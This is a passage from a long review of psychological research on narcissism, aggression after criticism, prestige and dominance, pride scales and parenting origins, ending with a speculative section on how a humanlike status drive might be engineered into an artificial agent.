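The studies of learning are harder to assign to either side because most used a single narcissism score. Only one study in Stöcker and Schütz's review scored admiration and rivalry separately, and neither had a statistically significant link with ignoring advice. So the people with a blunted error signal may not be the same people who ignore advice or blame their failures on bad luck.

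## When criticism provokes aggression

Narcissistic people sometimes try to hurt a critic as well as dismiss him. Psychoanalysts described this long before anyone tested it. According to the psychologist Sara Konrath, the first was Wilhelm Reich, who wrote in 1933 that such people react to wounded vanity with "cold disdain, marked ill-humor, or downright aggression". In 1972 Heinz Kohut called the reaction narcissistic rage.

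Narcissistic rage, as Kohut described it, is more extreme than a flash of temper. *Narcissistic Rage Revisited* (Krizan and Johar, 2015) quotes his description of a person who wants revenge "by whatever means" and can't rest until he has blotted out whoever dared to disagree with him or outshine him. Krizan and Johar draw three predictions from his account. The anger should be intense and easy to set off, shame and a sense of inferiority should feed it, and it should extend to people who did little or nothing to cause it.

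### Threatened egotism

Outside psychoanalysis, many researchers assumed that violent people think badly of themselves. Baumeister, Smart and Boden (1996), in *Relation of Threatened Egotism to Violence and Aggression*, found this belief in work on street gangs, terrorists and armed robbers, often with little evidence behind it. One study had measured the self-esteem of abusive mothers by asking only whether they wanted their child to grow up like them. The mothers had all recently been referred for child abuse, so they were almost obliged to answer modestly.

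The belief also fits poorly with what psychologists know about low self-esteem. People with low self-esteem tend to avoid situations that test their worth, but someone who picks a fight with a dangerous man probably expects to win.

Baumeister and colleagues proposed that violence most often comes from threatened egotism, in which a person thinks highly of himself and someone else judges him much less favourably. He could accept that judgement and think less of himself, but nearly everyone finds this unpleasant. If he rejects it, he may get angry with the person who judged him, which spares him from revising his opinion of himself. Baumeister and colleagues did not claim that all violence starts this way, and they allowed that low self-esteem might lead people who are already violent to choose weak victims.

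Their definition of self-esteem covered pride, honour, conceit and narcissism, so the review could not show which of these makes people dangerous. Some of the supporting evidence was also weak. In a later summary, *Self-Esteem, Narcissism, and Aggression*, Baumeister, Bushman and Campbell point out that people with manic depression are more violent in the manic phase, when they think highly of themselves, and that alcohol raises both self-esteem and aggression. But mania and alcohol also weaken self-control, which could explain the violence even if self-esteem plays no part.

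### The essay and the noise blasts

Bushman and Baumeister (1998), in *Threatened Egotism, Narcissism, Self-Esteem, and Direct and Displaced Aggression*, tested the idea in the laboratory and measured self-esteem and narcissism separately. In their first experiment, 260 students completed the NPI and wrote a one-paragraph essay for or against abortion, whichever they preferred. An experimenter collected the essay, supposedly for marking by another student, who did not exist. A coin flip decided whether it came back with low marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" or with high marks and "No suggestions, great essay!"

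Each student then played a game against the supposed marker, in which whoever pressed a button more slowly heard a blast of noise. Before each round, the student set the loudness of the opponent's noise, from 60 to 105 decibels, or chose no noise. The winner also controlled how long the blast lasted. Bushman and Baumeister combined loudness and length into one score. They reported mainly the first round, because in later rounds students mostly matched the noise their opponent seemed to be choosing for them.

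The more narcissistic students were, the harsher the blasts they gave after an insult (a correlation of .37) and, less strongly, after praise (.18). Self-esteem made no difference, but that result meant little because the self-esteem scale was unreliable in this sample.

The second experiment, with 280 students, used a much more reliable self-esteem scale, and self-esteem still made no difference to aggression. Bushman and Baumeister also told half the students that their opponent had marked their essay and the other half that their opponent was someone new. The table shows how narcissism correlated with aggression in each group of 70.

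| Comment on the essay | Playing against the marker | Playing against someone new |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | .25 | .14 |
| Praise | −.10 | .10 |

Only the .25 was statistically significant. Bushman and Baumeister conclude that narcissistic people selectively attack whoever insulted them. The evidence that an insult matters is fairly good, since .25 and −.10 are far apart. But there is only weak evidence that they spare bystanders, because .25 and .14 could easily differ by chance with groups of this size, and the test of the whole pattern fell just short of significance.

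A later paper, *Isn't it fun to get the respect that we're going to deserve?* (Twenge and Campbell, 2003), found that narcissistic people were angrier than others after a rejection. In the last of its four studies, those who had been rejected were more aggressive even towards an innocent third party. This is a little surprising if narcissistic people care about status and not about being liked, unless they take a rejection as a judgment of their worth.

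The noise-blast results also favour the SPIN model over hierometer theory, since the more narcissistic students responded to an insult by attacking rather than backing down. But this wasn't a complete test, because one stranger's rude comment doesn't lower anyone's rank in a group, and blasting someone with noise through headphones carries little risk.

In the group that faced the marker after an insult, more narcissistic students found the comment more threatening (.33), and students who felt more threatened were more aggressive (.24). This need not conflict with the evidence that narcissistic people have a weak brain response to their own errors. Those errors were wrong key presses in a dull task, which a person could easily overlook while still resenting a peer's contempt.

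Bushman and Baumeister think the danger comes from passionately *wanting* to think well of oneself, not from simply doing so. That would make narcissistic aggression a problem of motivation, as in the first view. But the experiments didn't measure this desire separately. We also can't tell from them whether entitlement was responsible, because the total NPI score predicted aggression better than any of its parts did.

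### The continuing argument about self-esteem

The low self-esteem theory still had some support. Krizan and Johar cite research in which people with low self-esteem, often children, were more prone to antisocial behaviour and delinquency. *Looking again and harder for a link between low self-esteem* (2009) responds to such findings by reanalysing an earlier experiment and reporting a new experiment, again using noise blasts. The most aggressive participants were high in both narcissism and self-esteem, and narcissistic people were more aggressive than others only after an insult or humiliation.

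Locke (2008), in *Aggression, narcissism, self-esteem, and the attribution of desirable and humanizing traits*, found a different pattern in 156 students. Students with higher self-esteem were less aggressive, and more narcissistic students were more aggressive. Because self-esteem and narcissism tend to occur together, each partly hid the other's link to aggression. The link between low self-esteem and aggression was stronger after controlling for narcissism.

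A noise-blast test measures one response to one insult, while a questionnaire can cover a person's usual behaviour, so the two kinds of study may measure different things. The laboratory evidence still makes it hard to treat self-esteem and narcissism as interchangeable.

### Evidence from 437 studies

*The link between narcissism and aggression* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2021) combined 437 studies with a total of 123,043 participants. Narcissism correlated at .26 with aggression and at .23 with violence, meaning aggression intended to cause physical harm.

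The correlation between narcissism and aggression was .29 when people were provoked and .12 when they were not. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the two measures have in common, about 8% with provocation and 1% without. If scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of people in the more narcissistic half will be more aggressive than average when provoked, and about 54% when unprovoked. With no correlation, it would be 50%.

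Most of the variation in aggression between people is unrelated to narcissism, but the link is reliable. Kjærvik and Bushman found it in men and women, students and nonstudents, and individualistic and collectivistic countries. It also held for every form of aggression they examined, including aggression towards bystanders.

The figure of .12 is small, but it matters for the theory because rage needs a provocation. In Ohio State University's *Narcissism linked to aggression in review of 437 studies* (2021), Bushman says narcissistic people are also more likely to be "cold, deliberate and proactive" in their aggression. In *Clinical Correlates of Vulnerable and Grandiose Narcissism*, Kaufman, Weiss and colleagues (2018) link grandiose narcissism in particular to proactive aggression and a drive for dominance. Krizan and Johar mention evidence that grandiose people are more aggressive partly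 because they enjoy aggression. All this fits the third view, in which antagonism causes much of the harm whether or not anyone has threatened the person's status.

Bushman and Baumeister suggest that a narcissistic person might resent being judged at all, even favourably. If so, some of the aggression that researchers counted as unprovoked, such as that of students who had just read "great essay!", may have been partly provoked by the evaluation. Bushman and Baumeister's results are unclear on this, since praised students higher in narcissism were more aggressive towards the marker in the first experiment but not in the second.

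### Grandiose or vulnerable rage

Almost all of the early experiments used the NPI, which measures only grandiose narcissism. Krizan and Johar argue that these experiments therefore studied the wrong people. Kohut's account describes someone fragile, resentful and easily ashamed, but people who score high on the NPI are usually confident and report little shame.

In their own studies, Krizan and Johar also measured vulnerable narcissism, mostly with the ten-item Hypersensitive Narcissism Scale. The table shows correlations from the first three studies, in which people answered questions about their own anger and behaviour.

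| Sample | Self-reported tendency | Grandiose narcissism | Vulnerable narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 students | Expressing anger | .36 | .31 |
| | Bottling up anger | .08 | .40 |
| 161 adults | Physical aggression | .31 | .38 |
| | Verbal aggression | .28 | .28 |
| | Anger | .15 | .56 |
| | Hostility (a cynical view of others) | .07 | .58 |
| 374 students | Aggression in a conflict | .04 | .40 |
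| | Aggression towards bystanders | −.03 | .45 |

Vulnerable narcissism predicts nearly everything in the table, while grandiose narcissism predicts some kinds of aggression but little anger. Krizan and Johar pooled all four of their studies and found that anger correlated .42 with vulnerable narcissism and .06 with grandiose narcissism.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks from those two numbers. Krizan and Johar say that only vulnerable narcissism predicted outward anger in the first study, yet the correlation for grandiose narcissism was slightly higher. The pooled figures also combine different measures of anger. One study included bottling anger up, and another measured brooding over past grievances. People high in vulnerable narcissism do a lot of both, but neither involves attacking anyone. Krizan and Johar concede that a general tendency towards negative emotion might also explain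 part of their results.

Their fourth study measured behaviour in 208 students who came to what they thought was a study of food preferences. The researchers excluded anyone who was suspicious, which left 182. Each student had to drink something bitter that another participant had supposedly picked for them. Some got unsweetened tea, and others got bitter melon juice, which they hated. Each student then chose a mild or a hot sauce for someone who disliked spicy food and would have to swallow all of it. That person was either the one who had picked the drink or a future participant who had written "Don't be a jerk and give me something I don't like!"

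Among those who had drunk the juice, 26% chose the hot sauce, compared with 9% of those who had drunk the tea. The juice raised the predicted share choosing hot sauce by 43 percentage points among people high in vulnerable narcissism and by 17 among people low in it. Whether the sauce was for the culprit or the annoying stranger made no clear difference. Grandiose narcissism had no effect on how people responded to the juice.

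Only about 30 people in the experiment chose the hot sauce, so the percentages are imprecise. The short version of the NPI was also not very reliable in this sample (.60), which would have made any effect of grandiose narcissism harder to detect.

The provocations differed too. In the noise-blast experiments, students competed against someone who had insulted their ability. Krizan and Johar point out that a competitive person might turn up the volume just to reassert himself, without being enraged. Being given a nasty drink doesn't reflect on anyone's ability or rank, so a grandiose person has no standing to recover. Students also chose the sauce in private, without risking retaliation. This would suit the cautious strategy that Mahadevan attributes to vulnerable people, and would fit the earlier suggestion that low self-esteem leads aggressive people to choose safe victims.

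Both groups of researchers could therefore be right about different people. Grandiose people may retaliate mainly against threats to their status, and vulnerable people against almost any mistreatment. However, Miller (2018) associates anger and aggression after a slight more strongly with grandiose narcissism. *Narcissism linked to aggression in daily social interactions, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes research in which grandiose narcissism was associated with more aggression in real encounters, especially when people were in a negative emotional state. This role of emotion suggests that retaliation is not only a calculated bid for rank. Kjærvik and Bushman also found that both forms of narcissism, and entitlement, were related to aggression.

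An experiment could reliably measure grandiose and vulnerable narcissism, then expose people to either an insult to their ability or an impersonal annoyance. If Krizan and Johar are right, the insult should provoke both groups and the annoyance only the vulnerable one. Measuring anger before people have a chance to retaliate would help show whether grandiose people are angry or merely determined to win.

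### From shame to anger

Clinicians explain the rage of vulnerable narcissists with a cycle called the shame-rage spiral. Criticism makes them feel exposed and inferior. The feeling is so painful that they turn it into anger at the critic, which shifts the blame and gives them some relief. If the anger lasts, it adds to their shame and guilt, which make them angrier.

Suppose an insecure teacher overhears a colleague joking about her untidy classroom. She is ashamed at first, but by evening she decides he is a bully and sends him a furious message. The next morning she is ashamed of the message too, and blames him for provoking it.

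There is experimental evidence that shame can make people angry. In *Turning shame inside-out*, Thomaes, Stegge and colleagues exposed young adolescents to either a shameful event or a neutral one, and the shameful event made them angrier. In a second study, pupils reported shameful events every school day for two weeks and named classmates who had got angry, so the finding doesn't rest only on pupils' descriptions of their own moods.

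Krizan and Johar's evidence for the shame step is weaker. In their adult sample, vulnerable people were more prone to shame, but anger was almost unrelated to a tendency to judge oneself badly after a failure (.08). It was more closely related to a tendency to hide or withdraw (.32). After the bitter juice, vulnerable people became more dejected, but their increase in shame was not statistically significant. The model that Krizan and Johar tested in their third study explained aggression through mistrust and brooding and did not include shame, so a suspicious person who broods over insults could be aggressive without feeling ashamed.

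Low self-worth is probably not necessary for aggression either. Thomaes, Bushman and colleagues (2008), in *Trumping shame by blasts of noise*, studied 163 children aged 10 to 13. ScienceBlog's *Shaming some kids makes them more aggressive* reports that children with high self-esteem reacted more aggressively to shame than those with low self-esteem. Bushman's explanation is that children with low self-esteem don't feel a need to protect their egos. This is close to the original idea of threatened egotism.

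### Envy and contempt

Raftopoulos and Unterrainer (2025), in *The envy-contempt spiral*, offer a separate account of hostility in grandiose narcissism. In their account, grandiose people have a strong status motive and a lasting tendency to envy those who are better off. When someone outshines them, they begin to feel envy, which is painful because it implies that they are inferior. Contempt then arises automatically and suppresses the envy, because a person they see as worthless has nothing worth envying.

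Martin, who competed with fellow designer Leila for a project, would feel brief, sharp envy of her better design, then come to see her as a mediocrity who is good with spreadsheets. He would stop answering her messages and roll his eyes when she spoke, though he might not shout at her or plot against her.

The account also tries to explain why narcissistic people's close relationships go bad. As a couple grow closer, a grandiose man comes to depend on his partner's admiration. Raftopoulos and Unterrainer think he experiences this dependence as inferiority, so he begins to despise the person whose praise he needs.

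Nobody has tested this theoretical sequence as a whole. In research that supports it indirectly, people prone to contempt were also more narcissistic and more envious. In another study, narcissistic rivalry was associated with malicious envy, and narcissistic admiration with a more benign kind. But grandiose narcissism as a whole tends to come with slightly less envy. Raftopoulos and Unterrainer argue that this is because contempt has already suppressed the envy. Like the mask model, this account is hard to refute, because both envy and its absence can count as support. To test it, researchers would have to detect the envy before the contempt sets in, or prevent the contempt and see whether envy appears.

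Contempt also explains derision, exclusion and indifference to a rival's feelings better than it explains the noise blasts, because someone who considered his critic beneath notice would have little reason to punish him.

### What has reduced the aggression

Konrath, Bushman and Campbell (2006), in *Attenuating the Link Between Threatened Egotism and Aggression*, found that a trivial similarity to their critic could stop narcissistic people from retaliating. They used the essay and the noise blasts again, in two experiments with a total of 716 students. Before the partner criticised their essay, some students were told that they and the partner had the same birthday or fingerprint type. Without this information, the more narcissistic students were especially aggressive towards a critic. Narcissism no longer predicted aggression among students who believed they shared something with the critic.

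In *Don't shoot! We're both Virgos* (University of Michigan, 2006), Konrath suggests that narcissistic aggression thrives when the connection between two people is weak. A less warm explanation is that a narcissistic person may go easy on someone who resembles him because hurting that person feels a little like hurting himself. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with Kohut's picture of an uncontrollable need for revenge, at least in students who score high on the NPI. But it doesn't show that mentioning a shared birthday would calm an angry boss, because the students faced a stranger once, for a few minutes, with little at stake.

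In *Reducing narcissistic aggression by buttressing self-esteem*, Thomaes, Bushman and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 405 adolescents, about 14 years old on average, to write briefly about either values that mattered to them, a form of self-affirmation, or something else. Writing about their values reduced aggressive behaviour in narcissistic pupils for up to a school week.

The researchers distinguish buttressing self-esteem from boosting it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Back-to-school dilemma* explains that bullies don't need to hear that they are wonderful, because their self-esteem isn't low. The exercise is meant instead to protect it from insults, and its success fits the mask model. But writing about family or friendship might also have made the pupils think less about themselves for a while.

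A later trial, *Evidence That Self-Affirmation Reduces Relational Aggression*, gave 503 adolescents a message against harming others through their relationships, for example by leaving someone out. Half also did a self-affirmation task, and relational aggression fell. The researchers did not select participants for narcissism, so self-affirmation may work on adolescents in general, not only narcissistic ones.

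Neither the birthday experiments nor the school exercise tested whether narcissistic people became better at using criticism. The comment "one of the worst essays" gave the students nothing to learn from. Someone who no longer wants to punish his critic may still ignore what she told him. Researchers could test this by replacing the insult with specific, accurate advice and asking for a second draft.

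## What separates healthy ambition from narcissism

The experiments on criticism and aggression compare people who score higher on narcissism with people who score lower. Someone with a low score may not care about status, so these comparisons don't show how a narcissistic person differs from someone equally ambitious who takes criticism well and doesn't try to hurt his rivals.

Narcissism may differ from healthy ambition in degree or in kind. If narcissism is just too much ambition, any increase in ambition brings a person closer to it, and a small excess makes them only slightly narcissistic. If narcissism instead lacks something that healthy ambition has, a mildly ambitious person may be narcissistic while a very ambitious one may not be. An engineer copying the human status drive would have to avoid making it too strong if the difference is one of degree, and avoid leaving something out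 if it is one of kind.

Foster and Campbell's finding that narcissism scores form a continuum doesn't settle this. It shows that narcissism comes in degrees, but not that it is a high degree of something else, just as continuous variation in weight doesn't make being heavy an extreme form of being tall.

### Feeling adequate and feeling superior

Brummelman, Thomaes and Sedikides (2016) argue in *Separating narcissism from self-esteem* that narcissism and self-esteem differ markedly in their features, consequences and origins. Psychologists have often described narcissism as too much self-esteem, and the three admit that they had done so themselves.

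Self-esteem is a feeling of being adequate. Morris Rosenberg, whose questionnaire is the usual measure of it, wrote that a person with self-esteem feels "good enough" but "does not necessarily consider himself superior to others" (quoted in Mahadevan et al.). Narcissism depends on feeling superior to others, which, as Grapsas et al. point out, implies seeing them as inferior. The people in an office can't all be better than one another, though they can all feel adequate.

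The large reviews mentioned earlier put the correlation between narcissism and self-esteem at just under .3, so the two share only about 8% of their variance. The correlation should be strong if narcissism were an extreme form of self-esteem. According to Grapsas et al., the link is stronger for agentic features of narcissism, such as assertiveness, while antagonistic features can even go with lower self-esteem. So the self-promoting side of narcissism looks more like an excess of self-esteem than the hostile side does.

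Grapsas et al. also report that people with higher self-esteem are generally less aggressive towards others, and people with higher narcissism are generally more aggressive. The noise-blast experiments don't all fit this pattern, so the safer conclusion is that high self-esteem doesn't by itself make people aggressive.

Self-esteem isn't the same as healthy ambition, because a person can feel adequate and have no interest in status. To describe healthy ambition, we also need to know how people gain rank.

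### Prestige and dominance

In 2001 Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that people gain rank through prestige, which is deference freely given to someone with valued skills or knowledge, or through dominance, which is deference extracted by threat. A junior surgeon might defer to one senior colleague because she wants to learn from him, and to another because he controls the rota and holds grudges. *Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status* (Cheng, Tracy and Henrich, 2010) calls both status, but only prestige qualifies if status means voluntary respect and admiration.

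Henrich and Gil-White argue that prestige arose once humans could learn skills from one another. People learned more by watching the most skilled members of their group, and deferred to them in return for access. A prestigious person therefore has reason to be approachable, because his followers can leave. A dominant person needs people to fear refusing him, so kindness may weaken his position. Neither route works everywhere, since threats can backfire in groups that restrain bullies and expertise may count for little in a prison.

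Cheng and colleagues linked these routes to two kinds of pride. Authentic pride is a feeling of accomplishment and confidence, while hubristic pride is a feeling of arrogance and conceit. The researchers proposed that authentic pride encourages the hard work and friendliness that earn prestige, and that hubristic pride prepares people to intimidate others.

They first tested this with an online questionnaire of 191 students. Students prone to hubristic pride described themselves as more dominant (a correlation of .48), and those prone to authentic pride described themselves as more prestigious (.51). Because people may misjudge their own rank, the second study had 91 male athletes from four university teams each rate five randomly chosen teammates. All the athletes had been on their team for at least four months. Again, hubristic pride went with dominance and authentic pride with prestige,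 and neither kind of pride predicted the other kind of rank.

The table shows how some other traits correlated with each kind of rank. "Genuine self-esteem" is the part of self-esteem that doesn't overlap with narcissism, and "self-aggrandisement" is the part of narcissism that doesn't overlap with self-esteem.

| Trait (self-rated) | Students: own dominance | Students: own prestige | Athletes: dominance rated by teammates | Athletes: prestige rated by teammates |
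|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine self-esteem | −.16 | .45 | −.03 | .24 |
| Self-aggrandisement | .56 | .15 | .22 | .17 |
| Feeling accepted | −.16 | .59 | .08 | .29 |
| Aggression | .55 | −.38 | .35 | .03 |
| Agreeableness | −.61 | .27 | −.39 | .15 |
| Conscientiousness | .15 | .39 | −.13 | .23 |

Aggression and agreeableness distinguish dominance from prestige fairly well in both samples, but narcissism does so only among the students. Cheng and colleagues conclude that narcissistic athletes are not prestigious in their teammates' eyes, because the correlation between narcissism and prestige (.17) was not statistically significant. But with only 91 athletes, that correlation is too close to the .22 for dominance to tell them apart. The larger gap among the students may partly reflect frankness, since students willing to call themselves intimidating may also be willing to admit to arrogance.

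Prestigious athletes described themselves as assertive and self-confident (.39), almost as much as dominant athletes did (.46). Teammates also saw prestigious athletes as more helpful (.39) and dominant athletes as less helpful (−.38). However, the same teammates rated both rank and helpfulness, so they may have thought better of people they already admired.

Dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated in both studies, so they don't seem to be opposite ends of one scale. A chief executive, for example, can have both. This favours a difference in kind, but the evidence is limited because Cheng and colleagues measured the rank people *had*, not the rank they wanted. Their measure would miss an ambitious beginner who has no prestige yet, and would include a shy expert who never sought it.

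The studies also can't show whether personality leads to rank or the reverse. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who get their way by coercion may become more arrogant as a result. They also suggest that extremely prestigious people, surrounded by admirers, may develop some arrogance because arrogance makes followers defer more to gain access to them. If so, success could make a person with healthy ambition more narcissistic.

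### The dispute over hubristic pride

In the questionnaire behind these findings, people rate how well various words describe them. Words such as "accomplished", "productive" and "successful" measure authentic pride, while words such as "arrogant", "smug" and "stuck-up" measure hubristic pride. Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins, who developed the questionnaire, originally thought that people feel authentic pride when they credit a success to effort and hubristic pride when they credit it to lasting ability.

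In *Conceptual and empirical challenges to the "authentic" versus "hubristic" model of pride*, Holbrook, Piazza and Fessler (2014) found evidence against both halves of this idea in four studies. People with high authentic pride scores credited their successes to ability as well as effort, while hubristic pride scores were unrelated to crediting either. People with high hubristic scores tended to blame their failures on their own shortcomings, and in one study they felt that they didn't deserve credit for their successes.

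That is a strange profile for an arrogant person. In a follow-up paper, *Further Challenges to the “Authentic”/“Hubristic” Model of Pride*, the critics conclude that the hubristic scale measures whether people think they have claimed too much credit or shown off. Someone who agrees that he feels "snobbish" may be admitting a fault rather than enjoying his superiority.

The developers defended the scales again in *The Viability and Validity of the Authentic and Hubristic Pride Scales* (2023), after a further critique by Leah Dickens and Brett Murphy. They argue that a large body of evidence supports the scales, though they agree the scales could be better. They also defend basing the scales on ordinary people's descriptions of pride rather than on a theory. By then they had given the distinction between effort and ability a smaller role, so their case rested largely on what ordinary people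 understand by pride.

In *How do laypersons interpret the Authentic and Hubristic Pride Scales?*, Dickens, Murphy and Duong (2026) tested that defence in three studies with 509 native English speakers. In one study, 93% of people could recall a time when they felt "successful, accomplished, and confident", but only 35% could recall feeling "pompous, conceited, and arrogant". Of that 35%, about half said they had felt proud of both their hard work and their talents at the time, and 30% said they had felt proud of neither. When another group described the emotion that each hubristic word suggested, they mentioned sadness about as often as pride.

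These results cast serious doubt on the hubristic scale as a measure of pride, though some tests were more informative than others. When people saw a whole scale and said what they thought it measured, just 1% mentioned pride for the hubristic words and 2% for the authentic words, even though nearly everyone in the dispute accepts the authentic words as a measure of pride. Dickens and colleagues concede that calling the scales "personality measures" may have steered people away from naming an emotion.

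If the critics are right, the .48 correlation between hubristic pride and dominance may arise partly because people who intimidate others know how they come across. People with high hubristic scores also have more anxiety and lower self-esteem, according to SPSP's summary of a meta-analysis by Dickens and Robins. The same would be true of someone ashamed of having behaved arrogantly. However, the distinction between prestige and dominance doesn't depend on the disputed scale, because Cheng and colleagues measured aggression and agreeableness with other questionnaires.

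### How narcissism and self-esteem develop

*Origins of narcissism in children* (Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the same upbringing produces both narcissism and self-esteem, as we might expect if narcissism were only an excess of self-esteem. The study followed 565 Dutch children, aged 7 to 11 at the start, and their parents. The families completed questionnaires four times, six months apart.

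The researchers compared two theories of how children become narcissistic. According to social learning theory, children adopt their parents' inflated view of them. According to psychoanalytic theory, a lack of parental warmth leads children to seek from others the admiration they didn't get at home. The researchers measured overvaluation by asking parents whether they agreed with statements such as "My child is more special than other children." They measured warmth by asking children, for example, whether their mother or father let them know they were loved.

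Overvaluation predicted later narcissism but not self-esteem, and warmth predicted later self-esteem but not narcissism. Knowt's *Origins of Narcissism in Children*, a set of study notes on the paper, gives the coefficients:

| Parent's behaviour | Child's later trait | Father | Mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | Narcissism | .066 | .068 |
| Warmth | Self-esteem | .108 | .064 |

If these coefficients are standardised, a child whose father overvalued them by one standard deviation more than average would score only about 0.07 standard deviations higher on narcissism six months later. Small effects could add up over years of overvaluation, but most of the differences between children must have other causes.

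The result also counts against the version of the mask model in which cold parenting produces the insecurity that a narcissistic person hides, though it doesn't rule out insecurity from another source. *Early physiological indicators of narcissism and self‐esteem in children* notes that overvaluing parents tend to make their approval conditional. They agree, for instance, that they would be disappointed "if my child was just a 'regular' child". A child who is told he is exceptional may therefore also learn that his parents' approval depends on it.

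Genes could explain part of the link between overvaluation and narcissism. A father with a high opinion of himself might pass on some of that tendency and also think his child is special, which could produce the link even if his praise had no effect. Twin studies can test for genetic influence. If identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, are more alike than fraternal twins, who on average share about half of the genes that vary between people, genes probably contribute. The same paper cites twin research in which both narcissism and self-esteem were partly heritable.

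Ohio State University's *How parents may help create their own little narcissists* reports that overvaluation still predicted narcissism after accounting for the parents' own narcissism, as measured by a questionnaire. This only partly addresses inheritance, because a questionnaire is a poor stand-in for a parent's genes. The statistical model also didn't remove other stable differences between families. Sadri and Yates (2026), in *Maternal narcissism during childhood and adolescent narcissism*, note that the resemblance between narcissistic parents and their children varies in strength from study to study.

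Later research supports parts of the 2015 finding. *The Apple of Daddy's Eye* linked fathers' narcissism to their children's narcissism through overvaluation, though it measured everyone only once. In *Narcissistic traits in young people*, participants who remembered their parents overvaluing them were more narcissistic, but the link was weaker if they also remembered a caring father. Narcissistic people may remember more praise than they received, so these memories are weaker evidence than a study that follows children over time.

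*When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017) followed 120 Dutch children and recorded how their parents praised them. Inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem, and it predicted higher narcissism only in children who already had high self-esteem, so its effect may depend on the child. Wetzel and Robins (2016), in *Are Parenting Practices Associated with the Development of Narcissism?*, followed 674 families of Mexican origin and linked narcissism to parental hostility when the child was 12. They studied warmth, hostility and monitoring rather than overvaluation, so their result doesn't contradict the Dutch one, but it suggests that overvaluation isn't the only path to narcissism.

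In *Raising children with high self-esteem (but not narcissism)*, Brummelman and Sedikides (2020) use these findings to recommend that parents give realistic feedback instead of inflated praise, encourage children to improve rather than to outdo others, and show affection that doesn't depend on success. Child and Family Blog's *Building a child’s self-esteem without turning them into a narcissist* points out that no programme has yet tried to raise self-esteem without also encouraging narcissism. It adds that some children want both to improve and to be superior. A trial would be especially useful because it could show whether changing how parents praise their children changes how narcissistic the children become.

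### What healthy ambition appears to need

The evidence mostly favours a difference in kind between healthy ambition and narcissism. More ambition doesn't seem to make someone narcissistic unless they also lack something that keeps ambition healthy. Four things seem to matter: wanting inclusion as well as status, judging oneself by the evidence, having a sense of worth that doesn't depend on rank, and caring about other people. People can have more or less of each, which would explain why narcissism scores form a continuum. No one has measured all four in equally ambitious people, so the list is an inference from separate findings.

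The evidence that a wish for inclusion separates healthy ambition from narcissism is mostly correlational. Grandiose narcissism has no consistent link to the wish for inclusion once researchers hold the wish for status constant, whereas prestigious people tend to feel accepted. The experiments with promised acceptance and shared birthdays offer only indirect support, because they may have made students *feel* more included but didn't test the effect of *wanting* inclusion.

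There is more direct experimental support for the idea that healthy ambition differs from narcissism in how people respond to evidence about themselves, because narcissistic people learned more when researchers prompted them to reconsider their mistakes. This doesn't show that better self-assessment makes anyone less entitled, and an ambitious person who judges his own ability accurately could still exploit people.

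There is also some experimental evidence that a sense of worth independent of rank is important. Writing about their values made narcissistic pupils less aggressive for a while, perhaps because it reminded them that they mattered for reasons other than their standing. The evidence from childhood that conditional approval does harm is correlational. A sense of worth independent of rank may also protect against some forms of narcissism more than others, because people high in narcissistic admiration already tend to have stable self-esteem.

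The evidence on concern for others is again mainly correlational. Grapsas et al. cite research in which narcissistic people were less motivated and less able to empathise, and athletes studied by Cheng and colleagues saw their dominant teammates as less altruistic and cooperative than others. These studies don't show that concern for others is what restrains ambitious people, although caring about a rival plausibly makes someone less willing to humiliate her.

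Helpful behaviour can also be a way of seeking status. Cheng and colleagues argue that generosity benefits prestigious people because their followers copy it, which makes the whole group more cooperative. A senior surgeon who teaches her juniors because she wants them to do well will therefore look much like one who teaches them to win their admiration, though the two may react differently if a junior becomes the better surgeon.

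## How a humanlike status drive might work in an artificial agent, and how narcissism could arise in it

Engineers can't specify healthy ambition directly in a reward function, so to copy the human status drive, or improve on it, they would first have to identify its components.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) guesses that one small brain circuit produces compassion, spite and much of the desire for status. He places it in the hypothalamus and brainstem, regions deep in the brain that handle hunger and other basic needs, but nobody has found it. Byrnes is confident about the general principles behind the circuit, but he calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". The 2026 preprint version still presents the theory as a sketch.

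### Why status can't be an innate goal

Byrnes argues that evolution could not have made status itself a goal. In his view, people are born without concepts and learn all of them from experience, so the pattern of neurons that represents a concept differs from brain to brain. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a political remark that implies he is stupid. To feel the insult, he has to know who Rita is, what her words mean and what she is hinting at. His genes couldn't have specified which neurons would represent this knowledge.

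But genes can build crude detectors for things like faces, voices and eye contact, and connect them to reactions such as pleasure. Byrnes thinks the desire for status grows out of these. Programmers would have a similar problem with a machine that learned its own concepts, because they couldn't simply find the part that represents "status" and attach a reward to it.

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues the opposite. Heterosexual men are attracted to particular physical features that tend to go with fertility, and learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make them less attractive. But nobody can list the features that mark status, because they vary between cultures and keep changing. This suggests that evolution somehow gave people the abstract goal of gaining status.

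Byrnes replies that the drive starts with face-to-face encounters and spreads to situations that resemble them, which is how someone can care about his reputation on an internet forum. He admits that approval and status do not always go together. For example, people might one day become addicted to flattering digital friends. Such an addiction would be a good test of the disagreement, since a person who wanted status itself should lose interest on realising that the flattery brought none.

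Others think the desire for status needs no innate drive. A child soon learns that her parents' opinions affect what she gets, so she may learn to influence those opinions just as she learned to control her limbs. Byrnes answers that people crave admiration even when it is useless. He would be happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could help him more. He also points out that the craving appears early in childhood and varies a lot between people, as innate drives like hunger do. These observations make an innate contribution plausible, but they don't show that it comes from the circuit he proposes.

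### From another person's feelings to one's own reward

Suppose Martin, the status-hungry designer, meets his director in a corridor. Innate detectors respond to her face, and his attention leaves his own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. During that time, he associates any active idea of a feeling with her. If she looks pleased, it is the idea of being pleased. He learned this idea from his own pleasure, so the older parts of his brain can interpret it.

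Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation". It is quick and involuntary, and it doesn't have to be kind. What Martin feels in response depends on whether he sees the director as a friend or an enemy, and on his arousal, a brief jump in alertness that reflects how much the encounter matters to him. Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram, but a rough equation captures the idea:

reward = friend-or-enemy setting × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

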